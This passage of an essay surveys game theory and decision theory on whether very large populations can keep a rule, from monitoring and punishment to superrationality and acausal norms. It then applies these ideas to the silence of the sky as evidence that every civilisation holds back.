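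Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, worked out how much influence members can have on a collective outcome. Their average influence is greatest when the outcome follows simple majority rule. If each member's conduct is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the chance that one member decides the majority is about 8 per cent in a group of 100 and 0.8 per cent in a group of 10,000. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a penalty of fixed size that depends on the collective outcome deters nobody once the group is large enough.

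These results depend heavily on whether accidents happen. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example without accidents, an alarm that rings whenever anyone breaches can sustain compliance in a group of any size, because each member knows that their own breach would set it off. With accidents, the alarm rings in almost every round if the group is large, so one more breach rarely changes whether it rings. A single weakest-link outcome is the same kind of alarm. A flood, for example, shows that some household neglected the wall but not which one.

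Sugaya and Wolitzky measure what a group can learn by the channel capacity of its monitoring, written C. This is the largest amount of information that a round's signal can carry about what the individual members did. In any equilibrium, the average amount that members could gain per round by departing from their current behaviour is at most

K × √( (δ / (1 − δ)) × (C / N) )

Here K is a constant that depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. If every member would prefer to breach in a single round, compliance can last only if the average gain from breaching is no larger than this bound. When the group quadruples in size and its monitoring stays the same, the bound halves. If members' patience doesn't change, the information must grow in proportion to N to keep the bound constant. A record with a separate entry for each member can provide that much information, but a reading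 of the river's pollution cannot.

The group does not have to watch everyone all the time, because random audits come close to the best possible monitoring in this theory. The earlier payoffs give a rough estimate of how many audits are needed. With δ at 0.95, a member permanently excluded from a benefit of 0.4 per round loses 7.6 in present value. For the expected loss to outweigh a gain of about 0.6 from a breach, the chance of being caught must be at least 8 per cent. That means auditing about eight members per round in a group of 100 and 800 in a group of 10,000. If the larger group could still audit only eight, a member who broke the rule would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being caught.

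The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel, enforces its rules on more than 7,000 members. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, it monitors their sales, and those who break the rules risk searches of their premises, impounded syrup, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Members do not seem to obey out of fear that one breach would start a price war. The cartel shows that precise monitoring and targeted penalties can work among thousands of members, but it has state backing, which a norm among sovereign members would lack.

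Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, connect the same problem to differential privacy, a computer science standard that limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. When signals meet a strict version of this standard, members in every equilibrium behave approximately as they would if the game were played only once. Monitoring that protects members' data this well also hides their breaches, so a group that wants both confidentiality and compliance has to give up some of one or the other.

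Good monitoring and targeted penalties can prevent only deliberate breaches. This theory assumes that any member may also break the rule by accident, and even perfect incentives would not prevent that.

### Who punishes, and how severely

Somebody has to impose penalties aimed at individuals. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing a defector benefits the whole group but burdens the punisher, so members who comply without ever punishing do better than those who do both. If everybody leaves the work to others, nobody punishes breaches.

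Boyd and Richerson proposed a solution in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. When enough members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish, and the penalties are large enough, each member does best to comply and punish. This holds whatever the rule is, so punishment can also sustain a useless or harmful practice. Punishment can therefore explain why a rule lasts without explaining why the population has that rule. Two populations with no contact could each keep enforcing opposite rules, which is a problem for the claim that punishment would lead separate civilisations to have the same motives.

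The burden of punishing also depends on how often people breach. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) address a limit of earlier models, in which altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups. Members bear the burden of complying in every round, but that of punishing only when somebody breaches. Where breaches are rare, members who don't punish therefore gain very little by it, and competition between groups can be enough to keep punishers common.

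Sanctions may also work only within a community. Wolitzky discusses research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty on schools and wells in western Kenya. School committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and the schools had less money. Miguel and Gugerty attribute this to people being able to impose social sanctions within an ethnic group but not across groups. Laboratory games in Uganda, which Wolitzky also reviews, support fear of punishment as the explanation over greater affection for one's own group.

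For every member to keep to the rule, the penalty must exceed the largest gain any member could make from a breach, not just the average gain. The size of the difference depends on how the gains vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which large gains are rare, a penalty about five times the average gain has an even chance of deterring all members of a group of 100. For a million members, the same chance requires a penalty 14 times the average. If the gains follow a Pareto distribution in which doubling the size of a gain makes it only four times rarer, extreme gains are more common, and the penalty must be six times the average for 100 members and 600 times for a million. A community may be able to raise its penalty from five to 14 times the average gain as it grows, but probably not from six to 600 times.

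### Breaches that are irreversible or hidden

The threats considered so far work because members keep dealing with one another after a breach. If an irreversible breach destroys a weakest-link outcome, a threat by the others to stop complying is empty, because their restraint would no longer achieve anything. Punishing the culprit takes effort and restores nothing. The others may still do it out of anger, or to protect the remaining rules, but a member who expects to be beyond their reach after the breach has little to fear. The same is true of a member with little time left, whose discount factor is close to zero.

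The group then has to act against preparations for the breach. If preparing takes ten rounds and the others have a 10 per cent chance of noticing in each round, the member has a 35 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If preparing takes 50 rounds, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent. An act that needs years of visible construction is therefore much easier to prevent than one that somebody can commit in an afternoon, even if the penalties and the harm are the same.

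A group needs a larger penalty when members can break the rule in secret, because a member who weighs the risk multiplies the penalty by the probability of detection. If that probability is 1 per cent, the penalty must be 60 to offset a gain of 0.6, which is about eight times the loss from permanent exclusion in the earlier example. At some point the group has no larger penalty to impose, and only better detection can deter violations.

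Records do not help much if members control them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) analyses players who choose which parts of their past to disclose, and finds that sufficiently long-lived players almost never cooperate in any equilibrium. A player who lives long enough can collect as many good reports as anyone asks for, and can hide later misconduct by withholding the bad reports.

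Online markets have had similar problems. Wolitzky notes that a seller with a bad rating can often rejoin under another name, so the worst penalty is to be treated as a newcomer. Victims may also keep quiet. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often waited for a buyer's rating and, if it was bad, gave the buyer a bad rating in return, which discouraged cheated buyers from complaining. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings. Treaty members that depend on one another for trade could be similarly reluctant to report a breach.

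### When each member's choice depends on the others

Even where members can gain by complying, they have to expect one another to comply. In some cases this expectation is enough to keep them to the rule without punishment, because anyone who broke it would spoil an outcome they also value. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, study a shared benefit worth 1 to each member, which survives only if no more than a fixed number of members shirk. A member who complies gives up c. A member's choice affects the benefit only when the number of others who shirk is exactly at the limit, so a member gains by complying only if the probability of this is greater than c.

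In their model, behaviours that earn more become more common. When the cost is low enough, the population can settle at a stable point where a small share of members shirk. If more than a certain larger share shirk to begin with, it slides to a state in which everyone does. The following values come from their equations, for a cost of 0.2 and a limit of one shirker:

| Group size | Share who shirk at the stable point | Chance that nobody in the group shirks | Share of shirkers beyond which compliance collapses |
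|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.75 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 0.77 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.026% | 0.77 | 0.25% |

Compliance rises with group size and approaches 100 per cent, contrary to the usual rule that larger groups cooperate less. But about a quarter of groups of every size contain at least one shirker. Larger groups also have to start much closer to full compliance, because a level of shirking that a group of ten would easily survive causes a group of 1,000 to collapse.

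If the limit is zero, as with the sea wall, full compliance is stable, because a household that neglects its section loses its own protection. But doubt about whether others will comply can undermine it. With a cost of 0.2, maintaining the wall is worthwhile only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that all the others will do so. In a village of 100, this condition fails if each of the others independently has more than a 1.6 per cent chance of breaching the rule. In a town of 1,000, the threshold is 0.16 per cent. Households may then neglect the wall because they do not trust one another, even though they all want to keep the sea out.

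*The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by the economist Peyton Young, models people drawn from a large population to play the same game again and again. Each person looks at a sample of recent plays and usually chooses the best reply to it, but with some small probability ε does something else through error or experiment. The population settles into a convention and can stay there for a very long time, until enough people happen to deviate at around the same time that the best reply changes and the population moves to another convention. When ε is very small, the population spends nearly all its time in the conventions that take the most deviations to dislodge.

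A simple version shows how durable such a pattern can be. Suppose that people look at ten recent acts and abandon a rule only if at least four were breaches, and that each act has a 1 per cent chance of being a breach by mistake. The chance that a given ten acts include four or more mistakes is about two in a million. The rule can therefore outlast thousands of isolated breaches, with about 10,000 in every million acts. That is good enough for a rule of the road, but for a weakest-link outcome, which a single breach can ruin, the rule has already failed after the first hundred acts or so, long before anyone would say that the norm had broken down.

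In Young's model, everyone has the same reasons to conform. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter instead gives people different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter.

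The two crowds are almost identical, yet an observer would probably describe one as a mob and the other as law-abiding people with a single troublemaker. Granovetter argued that one cannot infer people's dispositions from the outcome. This is also true when nobody riots. If the person with threshold 0 stays at home, the other 99 people in the first crowd do nothing, although one broken window would still lead all of them to riot. A norm that nobody has broken could therefore still collapse after a single breach.

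This also happens with a less artificial spread of thresholds. Granovetter considered a large crowd whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25 per cent. As the standard deviation increases, the share who riot rises slowly to about 6 per cent, then jumps to nearly everyone when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2. The average threshold is the same on either side of the jump, so surveys of average support for a norm would not detect the difference.

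### Treaties and the free driver

States can try to replace mutual expectations with a treaty, but no higher authority compels them to sign it or stay in it. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines the consequences. In that paper, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

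In a simple case with N identical states, each unit of pollution that any state cuts is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2. A state on its own cuts one unit. Each of k treaty members takes the other members' benefits into account and cuts k units. The total cut is therefore k² + N − k, and a member's payoff is

k² + N − k − k²/2 = k²/2 + N − k

If one member leaves, the remaining k − 1 members reduce their cuts to k − 1 units each, and the state that left cuts one unit. It then receives

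(k − 1)² + N − (k − 1) − 1/2

Staying is at least as good as leaving only if k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, so k can be at most 3. This limit does not depend on N, so a treaty with four members loses one whether ten states share the problem or 200.

The shortfall is enormous when N is large. With 100 states, each would receive 5,000 under full cooperation and 99.5 without a treaty. Under a treaty with three members, each member receives 101.5 and each outsider 105.5, because outsiders benefit from the members' extra cuts without making such cuts themselves. Full cooperation would not last, because a state that left would receive 9,801.5 while the other 99 went on cutting almost as much as before.

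Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found that many states can belong to a self-enforcing agreement when full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve separately. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed anyone's behaviour. His result also assumes that the other members can respond to a state's departure only by cutting pollution less themselves. If they can restrict trade with that state, or if its departure would destroy an outcome it needs, more states may find it worthwhile to stay.

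Barrett's outsiders contribute too little to something that everyone wants. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), by the economist Martin Weitzman, describes the opposite problem. His example is cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, which one country might afford alone. Suppose that five countries want cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 2 degrees. The last country will supply 2 degrees because no other country is supplying that much, and the other four will get more cooling than they want. Weitzman calls this country a free driver, in contrast to a free rider, who leaves the work to others.

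The result resembles the unilateralist's curse, but pooling information would not prevent it, because Weitzman's countries may agree on every fact and still want different temperatures. The outcome also becomes more extreme as the number of countries grows. If the amounts they want follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten countries, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

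Weitzman proposed that countries should set the amount by a supermajority vote, which would take the decision away from the free driver. The free driver has the least reason to accept such a vote, so the other countries would need a way to hold it to the result. They might threaten sanctions, pay it to stop at a lower level, or release warming gases to offset the excess. Each of these works best when the act is continuous and the countries can bargain over how much of it to allow. If the act is a single irreversible step, they have to deter or pay off every country that would gain from it, starting with the keenest, before any of them acts.

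## Agents that reason alike without contact

Penalties, audits and treaties all require members to deal with one another. This would be hard for civilisations on opposite sides of the Galaxy, and others may be so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. They could still follow the same rule if each worked out for itself that it should. Their shared reasoning would then be a common cause of compliance, which a very large population needs for a realistic chance of unanimity.

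### Superrationality

The best-known argument of this kind is in the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns. In 1983 he wrote to 20 friends and offered them a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each had to choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting anyone, and that one choice applied in a pairing with each of the other 19. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. But whatever the others did, a player earned at least $19 more by defecting.

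Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate anyway, for the following reasons:

1. Every player decides by reasoning alone, knows that the others do too, knows that they know it, and so on.
2. All of them face the same problem, so if reasoning settles it, they all reach the same answer.
3. Either everyone will therefore cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. Each player prefers $57 to $19.
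5. Each player should therefore cooperate.

Hofstadter called players who reason in this way superrational. Their choices do not influence one another. He compares them to two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13. If one first gets 49 and then corrects it to 39, nothing changes on the other's paper, but the first child should now expect to find 39 there. Likewise, a player whose reasoning leads them to switch from D to C should expect to find C in the other players' envelopes, even if the others sealed them a week ago.

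Like a norm, superrational restraint depends on the expectation that others will comply. Bicchieri's villagers can form that expectation by watching their neighbours, whereas superrational players can rely only on their own reasoning. Superrational restraint is still not quite a norm, because nobody has to disapprove of a breach.

### What people did

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but decided that his choice could not affect anybody else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation can do in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators Hofstadter quotes did not give his argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting,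 another friend did not want to appear in print as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

The letter described the players as very bright but did not tell them that everyone would decide by reasoning alone, an omission Hofstadter regretted. The game was therefore a weak test of how superrational players would behave, but a better test of whether intelligent people become superrational when left to themselves. Most of these players did not. If each of the others has probability r of making the same choice as you, cooperating earns 57r dollars on average and defecting earns 95 − 76r, so cooperating is better only if r is above 0.71. The chance that two of the 20 friends, picked at random, had made the same choice was 0.56.

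Similar people under similar pressures may break a norm at a predictable rate without all making the same choice. The first seven replies that Hofstadter reports from his friends split five to two in favour of defecting. That ratio suggests a split of about 14 to six for the whole group, which was the final result.

Hofstadter also announced a lottery that anyone could enter. Entrants wrote on a postcard how many entries they wanted, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that 10,000 people read the column carefully. He calculated that a superrational reader would roll a die with about 6,667 faces and send in a single entry only if one particular face came up. If all 10,000 had done so, the average prize would have been nearly $520,000.

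More than 2,000 people wrote in. If only the 1,133 who asked for one entry each had taken part, the prize would have been about $880. But 33 people asked for a million entries, nine for a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) and 14 for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). Dozens of others tried to describe even larger numbers, and the prize shrank to practically nothing.

The lottery was close to a weakest-link case, because a single request for a million entries was enough to reduce the prize to a dollar or less. The thousands of readers who sent nothing could not prevent this. Hofstadter's table lists 68 people who asked for a million or more, or 0.7 per cent of the number of careful readers he assumed. Many of the 68 evidently enjoyed naming huge numbers and had little to lose, so they might have behaved differently with more at stake.

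The mathematician Bob Wolf, one of Hofstadter's friends, invented a purer weakest-link case. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses it, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter said he would obviously refrain. Wolf said he would press, even if the other 19 were all logicians.

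Everyone in Wolf's game wants all 20 players to refrain from pressing, and refraining is the better bet for each player as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other 19 will all refrain. If each player presses independently with the same probability, refraining is still the better bet when that probability is as high as 11 per cent. But even at 10 per cent, at least one of the 20 presses 88 per cent of the time.

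Reasoning alike can make this worse. A player who wonders whether somebody might waver has begun to waver too, and realises that everyone who reasons the same way is probably wavering as well. Someone now seems much more likely to press the button, which gives the player a reason to press first. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that quick reasoners would fall into it sooner than slow ones.

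### The causal objection

The defectors' main argument matches causal decision theory, according to which a person should choose the act with the best effects. On this theory, each player should defect and take the extra money, because one player's choice has no effect on what the others do. According to evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Cooperating may then be right, because it is evidence that similar players are cooperating too.

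*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) defends cooperation using a simpler game. Each of 20 players can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. If the other 19 are exact copies of you in identical circumstances, and nothing random affects the decision, you will all do the same thing, so you will get $38 if you give and $5 if you don't. A causal theorist can reply that giving still loses you $5 and that the copies' generosity is good luck.

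Even a causal theorist has reason to make a binding commitment to give if the copying has yet to happen, because the copies will inherit the commitment. As Oesterheld acknowledges, this argument gives a causal theorist no reason to cooperate with civilisations that already exist elsewhere, because a commitment made today cannot affect them.

A common objection to treating one's own choices as evidence involves a made-up gene that causes people both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who do not. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum is a bad sign because it suggests that a person has the gene, but refusing gum for that reason would be foolish.

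Oesterheld has two replies. First, the gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas similar agents choose alike because they use the same method of deciding. Some decision theories treat these cases differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with copies. Second, the gene presumably works by making people want gum, so a person who avoids gum only because of the study learns nothing about their genes from that decision.

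The second reply limits what superrationality can achieve. If someone acts only for a particular reason, their choice is no evidence about what people who do not share that reason will do. Oesterheld accepts that this applies to superrationality itself, and says that trying to cooperate in this way with 19 people who make fun of the idea would be fruitless.

Specialists disagree about which decision theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change a prediction that has already been made. According to a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent would take both boxes and about 20 per cent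 only the closed one, and decision theorists were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory stronger. But unanimity depends less on which side is right than on whether every agent able to breach the norm agrees, and so far even professional philosophers on Earth do not.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents too far away for anyone here ever to meet. He thinks the universe, or multiverse, is probably so large that some of its inhabitants think about these problems much as people here do but value different things. He first called cooperation with them multiverse-wide superrationality. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

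Suppose a civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has almost eliminated it nearby. It could reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 unit by its own values, or build a happy and artistic society, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, a civilisation that cares about art may already have plenty of it and could relieve a great deal of suffering with few resources. If the two reason similarly enough, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too, and both do better than if each pursued only its own aims.

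The compromise that Oesterheld recommends is for all the cooperating agents to maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much each agent values different outcomes:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n

The aim is to choose the weights so that every agent gains equally if all adopt U. *Invitation to comment on a draft* explains that an agent need not benefit the same agents that benefit it, and that nobody has to check what anyone else did. The method requires agents to care about what happens in distant places and to have some idea of one another's values. It does not by itself imply that a civilisation should avoid expanding, since a civilisation with more resources could do more for everybody's values.

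This kind of cooperation also depends on agents knowing little about one another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who can predict people's answers almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly any evidence about theirs, and the reason to cooperate disappears. Reliable news that everyone else was cooperating would have the same effect. Good monitoring, which groups that rely on penalties need, can therefore remove superrational agents' reason to comply, unless they committed themselves before they heard the news or use a decision theory under which they act as though they had. Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. This would apply to AI developers who follow their rivals' work closely.

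### Which norms distant agents might share

Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) applies similar reasoning to norms. Discussions of cooperation without contact often imagine two civilisations that simulate each other, each simulation containing another, without end. Critch thinks they would do better to write arguments or proofs about each other, which need not go on for ever. He cites a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "everyone complies" and □x for "there is a proof that everyone complies". Suppose that all members will comply if they have a proof that □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof of full compliance, everyone does comply. In symbols, the assumption is

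□(□x → x) → x

Let x be the statement that everyone complies, and let □x mean that x can be proved. Assume that everyone complies if □x → x can be proved. Any proof of x can be turned into a proof of □x → x, because □x → x is true whenever x is. So if x can be proved, everyone complies by the assumption. This argument proves □x → x, so by the assumption again, everyone complies.

The lemma shows that mutual expectations can support compliance without an endless regress. But it assumes that all members are disposed to comply when they see the proof. If one is not, the conclusion no longer follows. A critical review posted below *Acausal normalcy* adds that searching for such proofs is computationally intractable and that nobody knows a natural way to extend the method far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

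Critch suggests that norms about respecting boundaries are the most likely to be widely shared, because living things and societies all depend on boundaries of some kind. For example, he thinks aliens should obtain our consent "in some fashion" before visiting Earth. This resembles the zoo hypothesis, although asking for consent would normally require contact. He says only that such norms are probably common, and warns that they are not laws of physics. Humans often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. The reviewer doubts that human morality is much of a guide to what distant civilisations agree on, since most of them might share norms unfamiliar to us, such as one against logarithmic spirals.

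In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch claims that distant beings could recognise some of the same norms without contact. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris but cannot contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to choose the obvious place. Critch asks a similar question about morality, namely what a vast variety of intelligent beings would call good or bad if each were trying to give the most common answer and all knew it. He argues that they would call stealing bad, because any society needs some stability in who controls what. This argument is short enough for very different minds to find, and it is hard to imagine a society that openly approved of stealing.

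A reader commenting on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objects that the answer depends on how the question is framed. If the beings consider stealing from their own group and stealing from outsiders separately, they may agree that the first is bad and the second good. This matters for any rule between civilisations, because other civilisations are outsiders. Critch responds in the essay that even a society that robbed outsiders could recognise the broader rule as the expected answer, though it might choose not to follow it. He says that a norm could be the expected answer even if only about 1 per cent of the population followed it, and that agreement could be far from universal.

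In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "cosmic host", the being or set of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation that we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, but only that it may have norms. Its members might be in conflict, independent or united. They could come to share norms because technologically advanced societies develop similar values, because they interact, or because they model one another's choices and adjust their own.

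Bostrom says little about what the norms would require beyond cooperation, modesty and respect for the host's preferences, and he allows that members might use some of their resources as they please. If the host cannot reach our region, its norms may have very little influence here now, because humans know little about them and often lack the motivation to follow them. Bostrom also argues, tentatively, that the host may disfavour delays that greatly raise the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI developers trying to follow cosmic norms might therefore conclude that they should oppose a lasting limit on AI.

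### From broad agreement to unanimity

All these proposals depend on very different minds reasoning in similar ways. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online essay, argues that this assumption needs better grounding, for AI systems as well as aliens. Oesterheld considers the objection that people's decisions might correlate only with those of their near-copies. He replies that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values, so agents who want very different things could still decide in the same way. His argument shows that such agents are possible, but not how common they are.

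Evidential cooperation can work even if only a small fraction of a large population reasons alike. In the game where a player can keep $5 or give $2 to each of the others, suppose that a player's giving makes each of n others more likely to give by a probability p. Giving is worthwhile on average if 2np is greater than 5. With 19 others, p must be more than about 13 percentage points, but with a million it need only be more than one in 400,000. Oesterheld can therefore assume that 99.99 per cent of agents do not correlate with us at all. If a billion others do correlate with us, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He does not mind that the uncorrelated agents benefit without contributing.

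This works because the outcome is additive. A weakest-link outcome requires everyone to comply, so any of the other 99.99 per cent could cause failure. Even among the agents who do correlate, a small increase in compliance achieves little. Suppose each of 1,000 such agents becomes 99 per cent likely to comply instead of 98 per cent, and they otherwise act independently. On average, ten more comply, but the chance that all of them do rises only from about two in a billion to about four in 100,000.

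Oesterheld also expects a few eccentric agents to follow the same reasoning and then do the opposite of what it recommends. He thinks they are too rare to matter much. That is a reasonable view for the compromise he proposes, but it doesn't help when a single breach is enough to defeat a norm's purpose.

Agents might instead form separate groups. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggests that only parts of the wider population may be in equilibrium with one another. If a million civilisations all reason alike, and there is a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning leads them to breach a rule, the chance that they all keep it is 95 per cent. If they belong to ten groups, and each group independently has the same 5 per cent chance of a breach, the chance that they all keep it falls to 60 per cent. With 100 groups it is 0.6 per cent, even though every civilisation agrees perfectly with the 9,999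 others in its group.

Excluding agents who refuse to cooperate would not solve the problem. Another comment on *Acausal normalcy* notes that in evidential cooperation, agents who try to exploit the arrangement automatically stop being cooperation partners. The others then have no reason to take the exploiters' values into account, but the exploiters can still send a message to Earth or build the forbidden machine.

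## The silence of the sky as evidence about universal restraint

People on Earth cannot watch distant civilisations decide whether to hold back, and have so far observed only silence. Silence is expected if the Galaxy contains many civilisations that all refrain from expansion and contact, but also if it contains none besides ours. How strongly it supports universal restraint therefore depends on how well the other explanations account for it.

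### Hart's argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if the Galaxy contained other civilisations, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonised it, as people have colonised the Earth. He concluded from their absence here that they do not exist.

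This follows only if nothing else explains Fact A, so Hart tried to rule out the alternatives. One is that travel between stars is too difficult. He replied that a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars, in 88 years. With nuclear fusion, it would need only about nine times its own mass in fuel to speed up and slow down.

Another possible explanation is that nobody has had time to get here, but Hart thought this unlikely. He imagined that humans send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that each colony later sends out its own. If the colonies never paused, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If they paused for about as long as each voyage took, the crossing would take roughly twice as long. Any civilisation that set out more than 2 million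 years ago could therefore have reached Earth by now. Since the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, Hart thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able and willing to travel between stars had appeared less than 2 million years before humans.

That left what Hart called sociological explanations, in which aliens could have come but did not. They might prefer spiritual contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or treat the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart answered that such an explanation works only if it applies to every race in the Galaxy at every time after it becomes capable of space travel. He made the same point about the idea that aliens visited long ago and went home. A mechanism that worked 50 or even 90 per cent of the time would not be enough, because every civilisation that had the chance to settle here must have declined it.

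If each civilisation independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 35 per cent for ten civilisations and about 0.003 per cent for 100. Hart's conclusion mentions 10,000 civilisations. For an even chance that all 10,000 hold back, each would need a 99.993 per cent chance of doing so.

These figures assume that civilisations behave independently, which Hart did not show. He pointed out that no accepted theory predicts that all advanced civilisations will refrain from exploring, and that humans, the only technological species anyone has studied, have explored and settled every part of the globe they could. But civilisations might still share something that would restrain them all, even if no theory predicts it, and one species is a small sample.

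### Why every civilisation might hold back

Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed a common cause in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). A civilisation that can travel between stars also has weapons that can destroy it. In their view, civilisations that remain territorial and aggressive eventually destroy themselves, so only those that lose these tendencies survive. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) quotes them as saying that this change must apply "with very high precision" to every individual in the civilisation. The survivors would then be the least likely to attempt a galactic conquest.

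Their second argument concerned probes that build copies of themselves from the material they find at each star. The probes would multiply exponentially and, if nothing stopped them, could consume much of the matter in the Galaxy. Sagan and Newman thought a prudent civilisation would not build such probes and would suppress any that others built.

These arguments are a better reply to Hart than a shared taste for contemplation, because the causes they describe could act on every civilisation, whatever its biology and even if civilisations never communicate. A selfish civilisation has as much reason to fear the probes as a kind one, and if somebody builds them anyway, the others have a motive to intervene. Self-destruction is a danger even when only a minority is violent, because that minority could end the whole civilisation with a powerful enough weapon.

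A civilisation that is peaceful or afraid of its own machines holds back regardless of what it expects others to do, so most of this restraint would not come from a norm. In *The Great Silence*, the physicist and novelist David Brin (1983) reviewed the proposed explanations. Science Frontiers quotes a passage in which he imagines something closer to a norm, where an early, long-lived culture taught later spacefaring species to respect the hidden potential of life. Those species would share a rule, provided that the early culture reached each species before that species began to expand.

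### How reliable the restraint would have to be

According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the physicist Frank Tipler combined Hart's argument with John von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves. A civilisation would not need to keep sending out settlers, because a few self-replicating probes could spread from star to star without further help. If even one civilisation had launched them, they should have reached every star by now. Tipler inferred that humans are the first technological species in the Galaxy, and probably the only one.

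When Tipler made this case in the magazine *Physics Today* in 1981, readers were divided. The magazine printed a collection of letters, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, in March 1982. In it, Preuss and Bolin welcomed a challenge to Sagan's confidence that the Galaxy is full of civilisations, but Frank Drake, a pioneer of radio searches, objected that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. Drake estimated that launching one probe of several hundred tons at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States then produced in a century. He expected aliens to use such resources for a good life at home, and to make contact by radio if at all.

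The energy needed for a launch could explain why most civilisations never send a probe, but it is a weaker reason to think that none ever does. The Sun gives off 10²² joules in about 25 millionths of a second, so a civilisation that collected even a small part of its star's light could easily power a launch. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, his reply to the letters, Tipler (1982) divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. Drake's letter contains both, and the technical one is more useful for explaining complete silence, because if self-replicating probes cannot work, no civilisation has to choose not to build them. Jonathan Katz made this objection in another of the letters, pointing out that there was no evidence that people could build machines capable of "turning rocks into rockets".

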